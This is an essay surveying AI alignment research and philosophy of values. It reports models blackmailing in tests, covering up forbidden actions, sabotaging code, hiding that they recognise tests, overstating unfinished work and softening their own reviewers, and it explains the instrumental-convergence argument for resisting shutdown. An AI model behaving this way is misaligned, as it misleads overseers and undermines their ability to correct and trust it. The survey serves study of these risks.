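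Parents face a similar problem, because a child who hears only "don't hit your sister" has to guess how far the rule extends. An explanation narrows the guesses. The comparison between 15% and 3% is better evidence that reasons matter than the success of the advice training, because both datasets behind those figures used similar scenarios and ended with good behaviour. The advice data also differed in topic, format and how carefully it was prepared.

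The researchers also taught Claude about itself through documents that looked like ordinary pretraining text. Some were invented blog posts or podcast transcripts about the constitution, and others were stories about AIs that behaved well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. About 12,000 of the stories showed characters handling criticism calmly or setting reasonable boundaries, and adding these reduced misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, even though many described only a difficult conversation.

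People learn from stories too, but a child who hears about a brave girl already has fears of her own to compare with the girl's. The stories seem to affect the model by changing what it predicts an AI character will do next.

### How far do the lessons carry?

Kutasov and colleagues found that the effects of the documents survived later reinforcement learning. However, the reinforcement learning tasks were designed to make the model harmless, so they pushed it in the same direction as the documents. Training a model to solve difficult programming problems would be a harder test of whether the effects last.

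OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results from a similar method. Training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. In more realistic tests, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did about as well as one trained on documents about badly behaved ones. The two companies used different models, documents and tests, any of which might explain the disagreement. OpenAI describes its results as early and still hopes that other versions will work.

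Anthropic's assessment has also become more cautious. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He wrote this in December, seven months after the advice experiment. By then, Claude and other systems had attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic had described models from several developers sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

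*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that invented and tested ways to correct ten known faults in language models, including deception and flattery. The best methods generalised to a benchmark the agents had not used, to longer audits, and to models up to 4.7 times larger. They also outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But all ten faults already had public tests that the agents could use to measure progress. Anthropic notes that the audits are only proxies for real misconduct, and that nobody checked whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

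These findings are compatible if "generalises" can mean carrying over to similar situations or to very different ones. A correction can carry over from one test of deception to another and still fail when the model spends a week on a project with tools and deadlines. What people learn growing up doesn't always carry over either, as Milgram's volunteers showed, but most people who learn honesty at home don't have to be taught it again for email.

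### One bad habit and many others

Training a language model on one kind of bad conduct sometimes makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers containing insecure code. The models began to write insecure code, but they also became hostile and harmful in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Researchers call this unintended spread emergent misalignment.

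Two comparisons help explain this change. Models trained on secure code did not show it, so ordinary fine-tuning was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that was presented as educational did not show it either, because the flaws then had a legitimate purpose. The models that changed seem to have generalized from what the code implied about the kind of assistant that would put flaws in someone's program without telling them.

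Researchers at OpenAI found something like that implication inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into features that are easier to interpret, to look for features that would make the original model misbehave when strengthened. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the feature that did this most effectively responded most strongly, in pretraining text, to quotations from morally questionable characters. It also responded to prompts that try to get around a model's rules by giving the model a new character to play. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

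In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) extended this to four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features related to safety and to being an assistant. Adjusting single features could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of cases, or bring a misbehaving one almost back to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons before and after fine-tuning and reached a related conclusion, that fine-tuning reuses functions from pretraining.

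On this evidence, fine-tuning made the model more likely to use a pattern that pretraining had already built, rather than creating a new motive to harm people. People can change in a related way, as when someone who starts cheating at work comes to think of himself as a cynic, but it usually takes longer. A programmer whose boss tells him to leave flaws in a product does not normally start threatening strangers, because writing the bad code doesn't change his friendships, habits or conscience.

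This may also explain why bad lessons sometimes spread when good ones do not. Examples of an assistant secretly writing flawed code contradict what the model has learned about assistants, and changing the assistant's character is a simple way to fit them. A story in which an assistant turns down a bribe already matches that character, so the model can fit it with a small adjustment that leaves the rest of its behaviour unchanged. Training on reasons and stories may work better because it describes the whole character, though researchers have not tested this explanation directly.

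### When a model suspects a test

All of these measurements assume that models behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% when Anthropic tested it for misalignment. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the model had become much better at recognising tests. Since Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on scenarios resembling the blackmail test, its good results could reflect better values, practice on similar cases, or recognition of the test.

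Reading what the model writes does not always settle this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe another copy's internal activity in words, and a third to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something about the activity. Using this method on Claude Opus 4.6, they found cases in which the model represented the situation as a test but did not mention this in what it wrote. Lindsey expects the problem to grow, because Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

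People behave better under observation too, but psychologists can compare a person's answers with years of conduct that friends and colleagues have seen. The closest equivalent for a model is its record in ordinary work, which can look worse than its test scores. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that write up unfinished work so persuasively that reviewers believe it is complete. An agent that sets up its own reviewer sometimes gives it instructions that make the review less critical. Redwood Research tentatively attributes this to a general habit, learned in training, of playing down problems. If so, the agents acquired an unintended disposition that spread across many situations, as values do.

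### Values or a character?

One reading of this evidence is that training gives a model values much as upbringing gives them to a child, though through a different process and with less consistent results. In support of it, training on how to advise other people changed Claude's own behavior, and models did worse work for harmful causes without anyone telling them to.

On the other reading, the network is still a predictor that can produce many characters, and post-training has made it usually produce one of them, the helpful assistant. The honesty then belongs to the character, just as Horatio's courage in *Hamlet* belongs to Horatio and not to the actor playing him. This would explain why Sonnet 4 behaved worse under another name, and why strengthening one feature can bring out a villainous character. It also fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that, after training on the constitution,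 models gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?", a gap that remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

Researchers can test the two readings by removing the character while leaving the network unchanged. They can change the AI's name, place it in an unfamiliar format, or have it continue a document in which no assistant appears. Values that belong to the network should still affect what it does, whereas values that belong only to the character should disappear with it. Researchers can also check whether a model sometimes works harder for something without being asked, as an agent that cares about it should. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not do this. Finally, researchers can suppress a model's internal signals that it is being tested, then check whether it still behaves well.

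So far the results favour the character reading for models of Sonnet 4's generation. This reading still leaves room for a likeness to how people form values, because children also try out characters, and a boy who plays the responsible older brother for long enough may become responsible. If a network adopted a character in every situation, whether or not it was being watched, that character would guide its choices much as a value does. It would still be unclear whether the model cared about anything for its own sake. Researchers face the same difficulty when they distinguish strong alignment, which requires a system to understand values, from weak alignment, which requires only the right behaviour.

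Looking inside the network may help more than further behavioural tests. The features that respond to villains in books are among those that make the model itself misbehave. Researchers could check whether the features active when a model admits its own mistake also respond to an honest character in a novel. If they do, but become inactive when the assistant's name changes, the model is probably playing a part. If they stay active under any name, even when the model has no sign that anyone is watching, it would be reasonable to call its honesty a value.

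## Can a machine create new values, or only copy existing ones?

A girl who learns from her father to share equally gains a value that is new to her but very old in her society. When she later decides that equal shares are unfair if one child did all the work, she may have worked that out alone, although plenty of adults already think so. Much more rarely, someone comes to care about something that hardly anyone around them does, as the first opponents of slavery did in societies that took it for granted.

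Machines can easily end up with values that nobody else has. The badly taught agent in Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment walked in loops to collect a reward its caregiver never meant to give, and GPT-4o seemed to value Japanese and American lives differently, in a ratio nobody had chosen. But these values were accidents of training. To create a value, an agent would have to change its values itself, and philosophers disagree about how even people do that.

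### Working towards a value one does not yet have

The philosopher Agnes Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson. Suppose a man who cares about his health comes to value running because it keeps him healthy. His new value follows from an old one, so he has only worked out what he already wanted. Now suppose instead that a blow to the head leaves him with a passion for running. This value is new, but he did nothing to create it. Every change in a person's values seems to be one of these two kinds, and the same problem applies to how the man came to care about his health.

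The same difficulty applies to Rokeach's students, who came to rank equality higher. If another of their values led them to change the ranking, they were still working out what they already valued, and if nothing did, the change was arbitrary.

Callard thinks there is a third possibility, which she calls aspiration. For example, a woman hears a concert that moves her and suspects there is more in classical music than she can hear. She takes a class, goes to more concerts, copies friends who love music, and sometimes pretends to enjoy a piece more than she does. Part of her reason for doing this appeals to her as she is now, such as the pleasure of that first concert, but she will fully understand the rest only once she has come to love music. Callard calls this kind of reason proleptic.

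Aspiration escapes this dilemma because the later self sets the standard. Strawson's argument assumes that a later value must get its authority from an earlier one. The music student instead measures her present efforts against the person she is trying to become. Although her current desires, not her future self, explain what she does, whether those desires are well directed depends on a value she has not yet reached. A patient who knows she wants a cure can leave the medical knowledge to her doctor, but the music student cannot delegate her problem this way because she does not yet grasp what to want.

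A sceptic can reply that ordinary reasons are enough to explain what the woman does. She trusts her friends when they tell her that music is wonderful, and she wants to find out for herself. Later approval also does not show that a change was for the better, because a recruit to a cult may begin with an inkling, work hard under a mentor and look back with gratitude. Callard's examples, including fine food, religion and parenthood, are things that other people already value and can teach. Aspiration explains how someone acquires a value that others already hold much better than it explains how the first person came to hold it, since that person had no mentor.

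To aspire, a machine would need a partial grasp of some value, a way to represent that grasp as incomplete, and a tendency to act to improve it. Some existing designs come close. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* mentions algorithms that are uncertain about their reward function and learn it by observing or interacting with people. But people already hold the values these algorithms learn. If nobody could supply the value, the machine would need another way to tell progress from value drift, and no one has proposed a convincing one.

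### Experiences that change what a person cares about

In the standard theory of rational choice, a person picks the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

$$EV(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, v(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the chance that the action leads to outcome $o$, and $v(o)$ is how good that outcome would be. Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, argues that people who try to decide this way whether to have a child, by imagining what it would be like, cannot fill in $v$. She compares them to Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has lived since birth in a black-and-white room. Mary knows all the physics of colour, but she will learn what red looks like only when she sees it. Until then she cannot know whether she will find it joyful or frightening.

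Paul calls an experience like this epistemically transformative because it teaches a person something they could not have learned otherwise. Having a child is often personally transformative as well, meaning it may replace some of the parent's core preferences. A woman who now rates life with a child at 4 out of 10 might rate it at 9 once she is living it, and the formula does not specify which number to use.

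*Expecting the Unexpected* replies that people often know enough from similar experiences to estimate how much they would like a new one. Someone who helped bring up a baby brother, unlike Mary, has some knowledge to go on. That seems right about many decisions, though it deals better with not knowing what an experience will be like than with being changed by it. It can also be hard to foresee how an experience will change someone. War leaves some people kinder and others more callous, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) points out.

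A transformative experience can give a person new values, but on its own it leaves them in the same position as the man with the blow to the head. Callard accepts that such experiences happen but thinks they usually only begin the process. A man who happens to visit Osaka may discover that food can be extraordinary, then spend years learning to taste what the cooks taste.

Fine-tuning already changes language models in ways no one would have predicted from their earlier behavior. For example, training on insecure code made models hostile in ordinary conversation. But the developers chose the training data, so the models contributed no more to the change than the injured man did to his. A machine that formed values more as humans do would choose some of its own experiences without being able to predict their effects, then examine how they had changed it. Its makers could not predict the effects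 either, which is a good reason for them to hesitate.

### Choosing when reasons run out

Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, gives the will a larger role. In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), she argues that a person can sometimes turn a fact into a reason by willing it to be one. Suppose you have been seeing Harry for a while and he needs a kidney, but your existing reasons do not settle whether to give him one of yours. If you commit yourself to him, his need becomes a new reason for you to do so. Chang compares this to inventing a word. Someone who decides that "glig" will mean "clearly written, interesting, and insightful" gives it that meaning, at least for their own use.

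This power works only where a person's given reasons, the ones that do not depend on the will, "run out", and it can never overturn what those reasons already settle. A cancer researcher close to developing a vaccine, whose work would suffer if she gave up a kidney, may have most reason to keep it. Committing to Harry would make that reason less decisive, but she should still keep the kidney. No one can will away the reason not to cause needless suffering, either. Without such limits, an agent could justify anything by committing to it.

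Reasons often run out in what Chang calls hard choices. Suppose a student scores two careers on income and interest:

| | Income | Interest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 | 4 | 6.5 |
| Philosophy | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Law with a small pay rise | 9.2 | 4 | 6.6 |

A machine that relied on the averages would choose at random between the first two rows, and would choose law after the pay rise. But a student who is torn will probably stay torn after a small pay rise, so the careers were never exactly equal. In Chang's terms they are on a par, meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

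Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that AI agents built as optimisers can neither identify nor resolve hard choices. An engineer might try to help the machine identify them by giving it several sets of weights and having it report a hard choice whenever they disagree. Chang would probably not accept this, because she distinguishes hard choices from uncertainty and vagueness. She thinks people may toss a coin when they are uncertain or a concept is vague. In a hard choice they may not, and whether they commit to an option or drift into it shapes the values they have afterwards, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

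Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, reports Chang's view that machines should recognise hard choices and hand them to people, because machines cannot make commitments for us. Her theory supports this well, since it holds that a commitment creates reasons only for the person who makes it, so neither a machine nor a parent can commit on someone else's behalf. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI reports that she also believes a machine could never commit on its own behalf, but that does not follow from this argument.

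A programmer could easily make a machine behave outwardly like a committed person. When its scores left two options unranked, the machine would pick one and give lasting extra weight to whatever favoured that option, but never let that weight overturn a clear ranking. Whether it had made something into a reason or only changed a number depends on whether it has a will. Chang gives engineers little to look for as evidence of a will. She says that willing something to be a reason is different from believing, wanting or intending it.

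Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, doubts that an act of will alone can explain why commitments matter as they do, and proposes that people who commit hold themselves accountable. If this is right, a machine would have to treat abandoning its commitment as failing in a duty to itself, and researchers could at least look for this in its conduct.

Callard raises another difficulty for theories that explain self-creation through choice. In an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a young man must choose between staying with his mother and fighting for his country. If he already cares deeply about both, his choice develops one of these values rather than creating it. Chang can accept this, because she never claims that people create reasons out of nothing. Still, it means that commitment explains how someone settles the balance between values better than it explains how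 they come to have a value with no precedent in their life.

### Calculating where human values would lead

A machine might instead work out which values people would create and act on those. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It should also account for how people would influence each other if they "had grown up farther together", and act only where their wishes would agree.

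In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew this, he would ask for B, so in one sense he already wants B. In a harder case, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to be free of hatred one day. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of what Fred wants.

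The calculation can go wrong in three ways, for which Yudkowsky offers rough measures:

- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.

All three should make the machine cautious, and more cautious about doing things than about preventing them. If people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the machine should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should perhaps stop anyone from destroying the cheesecake that already exists. If the results are too chaotic, an early version of the machine should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

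A machine that predicts how human values would develop could act on values that no living person holds, such as a moral view that people would reach only after centuries of argument. But it would derive all of these values from human beings, so it would only be predicting which values people would create.

### The same experiences in a different order

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who later helped to write Claude's constitution, objects that human values may not lead to a single endpoint. Who a person would become after learning everything may depend on what they learn first. A small model shows how this could happen.

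Let $v$ be the weight a woman gives to strangers' welfare as against her own independence, from 0 to 1. She starts at 0.5. Working in a refugee camp pulls her towards 1, and living alone on a remote farm pulls her towards 0. Suppose she learns more from an experience when she already half agrees with its message $m$, so that

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + (1 - |m - v|)(m - v)$$

If she goes to the camp first, she moves halfway to 1 and reaches 0.75. The farm then affects her less, because its message is now further from her own view, and she ends at 0.56. If she goes to the farm first, she drops to 0.25 and the camp brings her back only to 0.44. Repeating both experiences makes the gap wider:

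| Visits to each place | Camp first each time | Farm first each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

After the same ten experiences in two lives, the woman cares almost entirely about strangers in one and almost entirely about her independence in the other. If she had kept a running average of everything she learned, she would have finished at 0.5 in both. Whether human values would converge therefore depends on how people learn from experience, and nobody has measured that well enough to say.

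Choosing the right order does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what makes an order right. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and reliably turns altruists into egoists. An altruist might call reading it brainwashing, but afterward she would call it an insight. Asking which process her improved self would approve of doesn't help, because most processes that change people's values could also make them approve of the change.

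Yudkowsky anticipates some of this in his proposal. He calls such divergence "spread", and where there is a lot of it, the machine should leave options open and wait for people to decide. Carlsmith also grants that a person's possible future selves might agree about a lot, for example that nobody should devote their life to eating bricks. The proposal could therefore still help rule out disasters, but it would help little with questions on which thoughtful people diverge. On those, Carlsmith thinks people have to choose who to become, treating their idealised selves as advisers they can overrule.

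### What people value and what they ought to value

Even if every way of forming values led to the same values, a critic could ask why a machine should adopt them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, point out that "lying is ethical" does not follow from "few people tell the truth", because a conclusion about what ought to happen needs at least one premise about what ought to happen. "Machines ought to have our values" would supply that premise, but Kim and colleagues consider it self-defeating, because people do not want all the values they observe in one another. For example, most people cheat a little but would not want a machine to do so.

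They therefore distinguish two kinds of alignment. Mimetic alignment imitates what people do or say they value, and would make a machine as honest as the average person. Anchored alignment bases its conduct on something worthwhile in itself, and would make it always honest, apart from recognised exceptions such as lying to a gunman who asks where your wife is. Microsoft's mimetic chatbot Tay learned from the people who wrote to it on Twitter, and soon repeated their racist remarks. A robotic wheelchair that learned to keep right by watching pedestrians did better, but only because its designers had put it among considerate ones, and it might have learned to shove on a crowded New York street.

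Defenders of copying the human process can reply that Tay copied the wrong thing, because human value formation includes criticism of what people currently do. In 1838, delegates in Pennsylvania voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote, and Kim and colleagues use this decision to show that a majority can be wrong. But other Americans argued against such laws at the time, and their successors overturned the laws. A machine would be bigoted if it reproduced only the delegates' decision and left out the rest of the process, which includes the argument that later defeated it.

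This is a good answer to the objection that a copy must preserve every fault, but it doesn't close the gap between "is" and "ought". People have also argued themselves into cruelty, and calling one change progress and another decline requires a moral standard. The defender has to add a premise, perhaps that people's considered judgments deserve more trust than their habits. Most people would accept that premise, but data about human development could not prove it.

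Anchors also need justification. Kim and colleagues try to derive some of theirs from the logic of giving reasons. For example, a man might steal a watch because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with the same reasons did likewise, shops would lock up their watches and he could not get away with it, so his plan undermines itself. This kind of test can reject a plan, but it does not establish what a machine should care about. Fixed anchors also bring back Byrnes's dilemma about locking values in. Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid in which a machine takes its standards from ethical principles and its facts from observing people. Such a machine could find new applications for its principles but could not replace a mistaken one.

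### Does valuing something require feeling?

*Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of alignment by how much the machine understands. A weakly aligned system can protect privacy by withholding listed kinds of personal data without understanding why privacy matters. Weak alignment fails for values such as dignity, because nobody can list all the ways to humiliate a person. Strong alignment requires a system to understand the value, reason about people's intentions, and represent the effects of actions. In the paper's tests, chatbots from 2023 and 2024 could explain dignity when asked about it, but usually missed threats to it that the question did not mention. Current models are far more capable, so the test results are now less relevant than the distinction.

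"Understanding" here is a technical term that implies neither feeling nor goodness. Khamassi and colleagues quote the philosopher Kathinka Evers's remark that humans are very good at interpreting dignity so that only one ethnic group has it. An agent can also understand a value without holding it, like the prison inmates with psychopathic traits. Something has to connect the understanding to the choice, and people disagree about whether that connection must be a feeling.

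Callard describes the work of acquiring a value as "acting and feeling, as well as thinking". A woman who picked excellent concerts but felt nothing at any of them would not have learned to love music. Sotala similarly treats a value as a concept that carries a good or bad feeling. The choices Paul discusses depend mostly on what an experience is like from the inside, so a machine with no inner experience could not face them as a parent does.

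Chang disagrees about commitment. She describes a wife who despises her husband and has no desire to help him, but who is still committed to him because she wills his interests to be reasons for her. If that is possible, a person can care about someone without having warm feelings for them. But the wife has had other feelings throughout her life, so her case does not show that commitment is possible for something that has never felt anything.

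This dispute arises partly because "feeling" has two meanings. It can mean a state that directs attention, changes how options rank and lasts for a while. Engineers can build such states, and the level of need in Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents is a crude example. "Feeling" can also mean a conscious experience, and no agreed test shows whether a machine has any. A machine with only the first kind of feeling could go through all the outward stages of aspiration and come to defend something that nobody had defended before. For anyone trying to predict its behavior, that would be a new value. But if valuing requires consciousness, nothing would matter to the machine itself, and it would lose nothing if its makers removed the value.

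## Could a machine far more intelligent than people have values unlike ours?

A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that such a machine would not necessarily be wise or kind. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is and what it ultimately wants are independent, like the two axes of a graph, so almost any level of intelligence "could in principle be combined" with almost any final goal.

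A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, whatever the end is. A very intelligent machine could therefore have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions to the idea that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal. For example, a very simple system can't hold complicated goals, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

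### Possible, buildable or likely?

People use the thesis to support three different claims: that such a machine could exist, that engineers could build one, and that ordinary training will probably produce one.

There is a strong case that a machine far more intelligent than people could have values unlike ours. Among agents that pick the action with the highest expected value, a more intelligent one estimates the probabilities of outcomes more accurately and considers more actions, whichever outcomes it values. For example, if a programmer reverses the scores in a chess program, the same search will find ways to lose instead of ways to win.

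How hard it would be to build such a machine is a separate question. A chess program stores its goal in a separate place, but a language model doesn't, and training changes what it knows and what it pursues together. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligence any particular goal, including a humane one. Jessica Taylor, who has written about the thesis at length, points out that Bostrom's phrase "could in principle" leaves room for some combinations of intelligence and goals to be much more natural than others. She contrasts his wording with a stronger version from Yudkowsky, in which pursuing one goal rather than another adds no special difficulty.

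*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that intelligence and values are not so separate in real minds. Animals evolved to perceive, learn and reason because this helped them meet their needs, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence can develop without any values, but it does not show that a machine's values would resemble ours. A machine rewarded in training for passing programming tests will learn to notice whatever helps it pass them.

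The claim that ordinary training will probably produce alien values needs evidence about training, beyond the argument that such values are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often go from saying such values are possible to saying they are likely. In a small poll reported in the essay, 14 of 16 respondents thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible.

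Arguments that a highly intelligent machine is likely to be dangerous often rely on the claim that only a tiny fraction of all possible goals are compatible with human survival. A machine with a randomly chosen goal would then almost certainly be dangerous, but developers do not choose goals at random. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, yet a model trained on English writes English. This does not guarantee safety, since training could also favour bad goals.

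### Can reason choose a goal?

Bostrom draws support from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes his remark that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". Suppose two drivers hear that floods have closed the bridge ahead. One wants to get home and turns round, while the other, a news photographer, wants pictures of the flood and drives on. They act differently on the same belief because they want different things. If Hume is right, a machine that didn't already care about human suffering could learn every fact about it and still do nothing to relieve it.

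Hume's view is controversial. Immanuel Kant, for example, thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume being right. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or might become extremely capable without ever forming those beliefs.

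Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from a fuller kind of rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would rather suffer agony next Tuesday than a slight ache next Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but the man could still be very skilled at planning how to get what he wants.

*Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. By that definition, the sand-counting machine would not be fully intelligent. But it could still outplan everyone who tried to stop it, which is why people worry about it.

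### Would it discover moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some things are good or bad whatever anyone thinks of them. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, humans and AI have a decent chance of agreeing about them. A machine that was a genuine moral agent would then adopt the true values even if its designers wanted something else.

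The view that a sufficiently intelligent machine would act morally depends on three claims, which Häggström (2021) sets out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*: moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. If each claim had an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 12.5%. People with psychopathic traits who know moral rules but give them little weight are some evidence against the third claim, although a moral realist can say that they lack full moral understanding.

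*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that realists disagree radically about what the moral truths are, so engineers could not use realism to check whether a machine had found them. The true values might also be unlike ours. Häggström cites Bostrom's example in which pleasure is all that matters. A machine that acted on that truth might replace people with an arrangement of matter that could produce more pleasure.

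Häggström also explains why a machine might keep a foolish goal after thinking about it carefully. Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. It can only judge the two goals by the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps its original goal. It would switch if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy its paperclips unless it changed, and promised it a huge number of them if it did. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) treats such cases as exceptions that depend on the machine's surroundings. Häggström concedes that his reasoning is partly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable goal of this kind, which the moral realist denies.

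### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept that the orthogonality thesis, which says that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, is true in one sense, but deny that it shows AI to be a threat to humanity's existence. The usual argument combines this thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim about control assumes general intelligence, which is like a person's but greater, and which includes the ability to question goals. For example, an adult playing chess with a child can see that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game, and let the child win. The orthogonality thesis holds only for instrumental intelligence, which finds means to a given goal and never questions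 it.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Those who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not also work out that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

Häggström replies that the machine could consider that idea but would reject it, just as it would reject the idea that the moon is made of green cheese. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, "better" means winning more games, and keeping a promise may not help with that. The machine could be dangerous with instrumental intelligence alone, so both halves of the argument can use "intelligence" in the same sense.

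This answers Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity, but only for a machine with a single, fixed goal. Häggström thinks people are flexible about their goals because they are confused about what they want. The students who came to rank equality higher suggest a more favourable view, that people can change their values thoughtfully when two things they care about conflict. A language model trained on human writing and several kinds of feedback is probably more like those students than like the Go machine. It might revise its values, but the result would depend on the values it started with. Häggström credits Armstrong with suggesting that a machine's goals might settle at one of several resting points, in which case its makers would need to start it near a good one.

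### Different goals, same means

A machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could be dangerous without being hostile to people, because of what Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. Some things help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so he expects many intelligent agents to seek them.

Suppose one machine calculates pi, another looks for cancer drugs and a third restores rainforests. Each would achieve more if it kept running and had more computers and electricity. Each would also have a reason to stop people from rewriting its goal, because a drug-finding machine reprogrammed to calculate pi would find no more drugs. People might want the same electricity, or want to switch the machine off, and either would interfere with its goal.

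Even a modest goal can lead to this. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine's only goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, counting them again might raise its confidence only from 99.9% to 99.99%, but if its goal includes no penalty for using resources, it has no reason to stop checking.

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, and his colleagues expressed the idea mathematically in 2021. In a simplified version, an agent can either shut down for good or stay on and then choose one of three other states. If the agent is equally likely to value any of the four states most, staying on is the better choice for three-quarters of possible goals.

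Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to this way of counting. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with nine harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different kinds of sheep. There are now twelve states, and three-quarters of possible goals are best served by one of the sheep-counting states. If the counting argument predicts behaviour, engineers could make machines safe just by adding harmless states. If a sensible agent would see that all sheep-counting is much the same, we can infer little about what it will do from the number of states. This objection weakens the theorem, but the case of the three machines doesn't depend on counting states.

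Thorstad has a broader objection that applies to those machines too. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Similarly, even if power is useful to an agent, it does not follow that the agent will seek it, let alone at the cost of humanity's future. To test this, he told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered that it would not, and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, since models do not always act as they say they would.

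### When the argument fails

Agents that care how they act, as well as what they achieve, may not follow the pattern. Suppose a machine values a cure at 10 and could raise its chance of finding one from 60% to 90% by seizing a hospital's computers. The expected gain is 3. If its dislike of taking things without permission amounts to 5, it will leave the computers alone. But if it values the cure at 100, the expected gain is 30, which outweighs the dislike, so it will seize them. This is why Balogh used a veto instead of a fixed penalty, and why Byrnes worries about the balance between a machine's motives.

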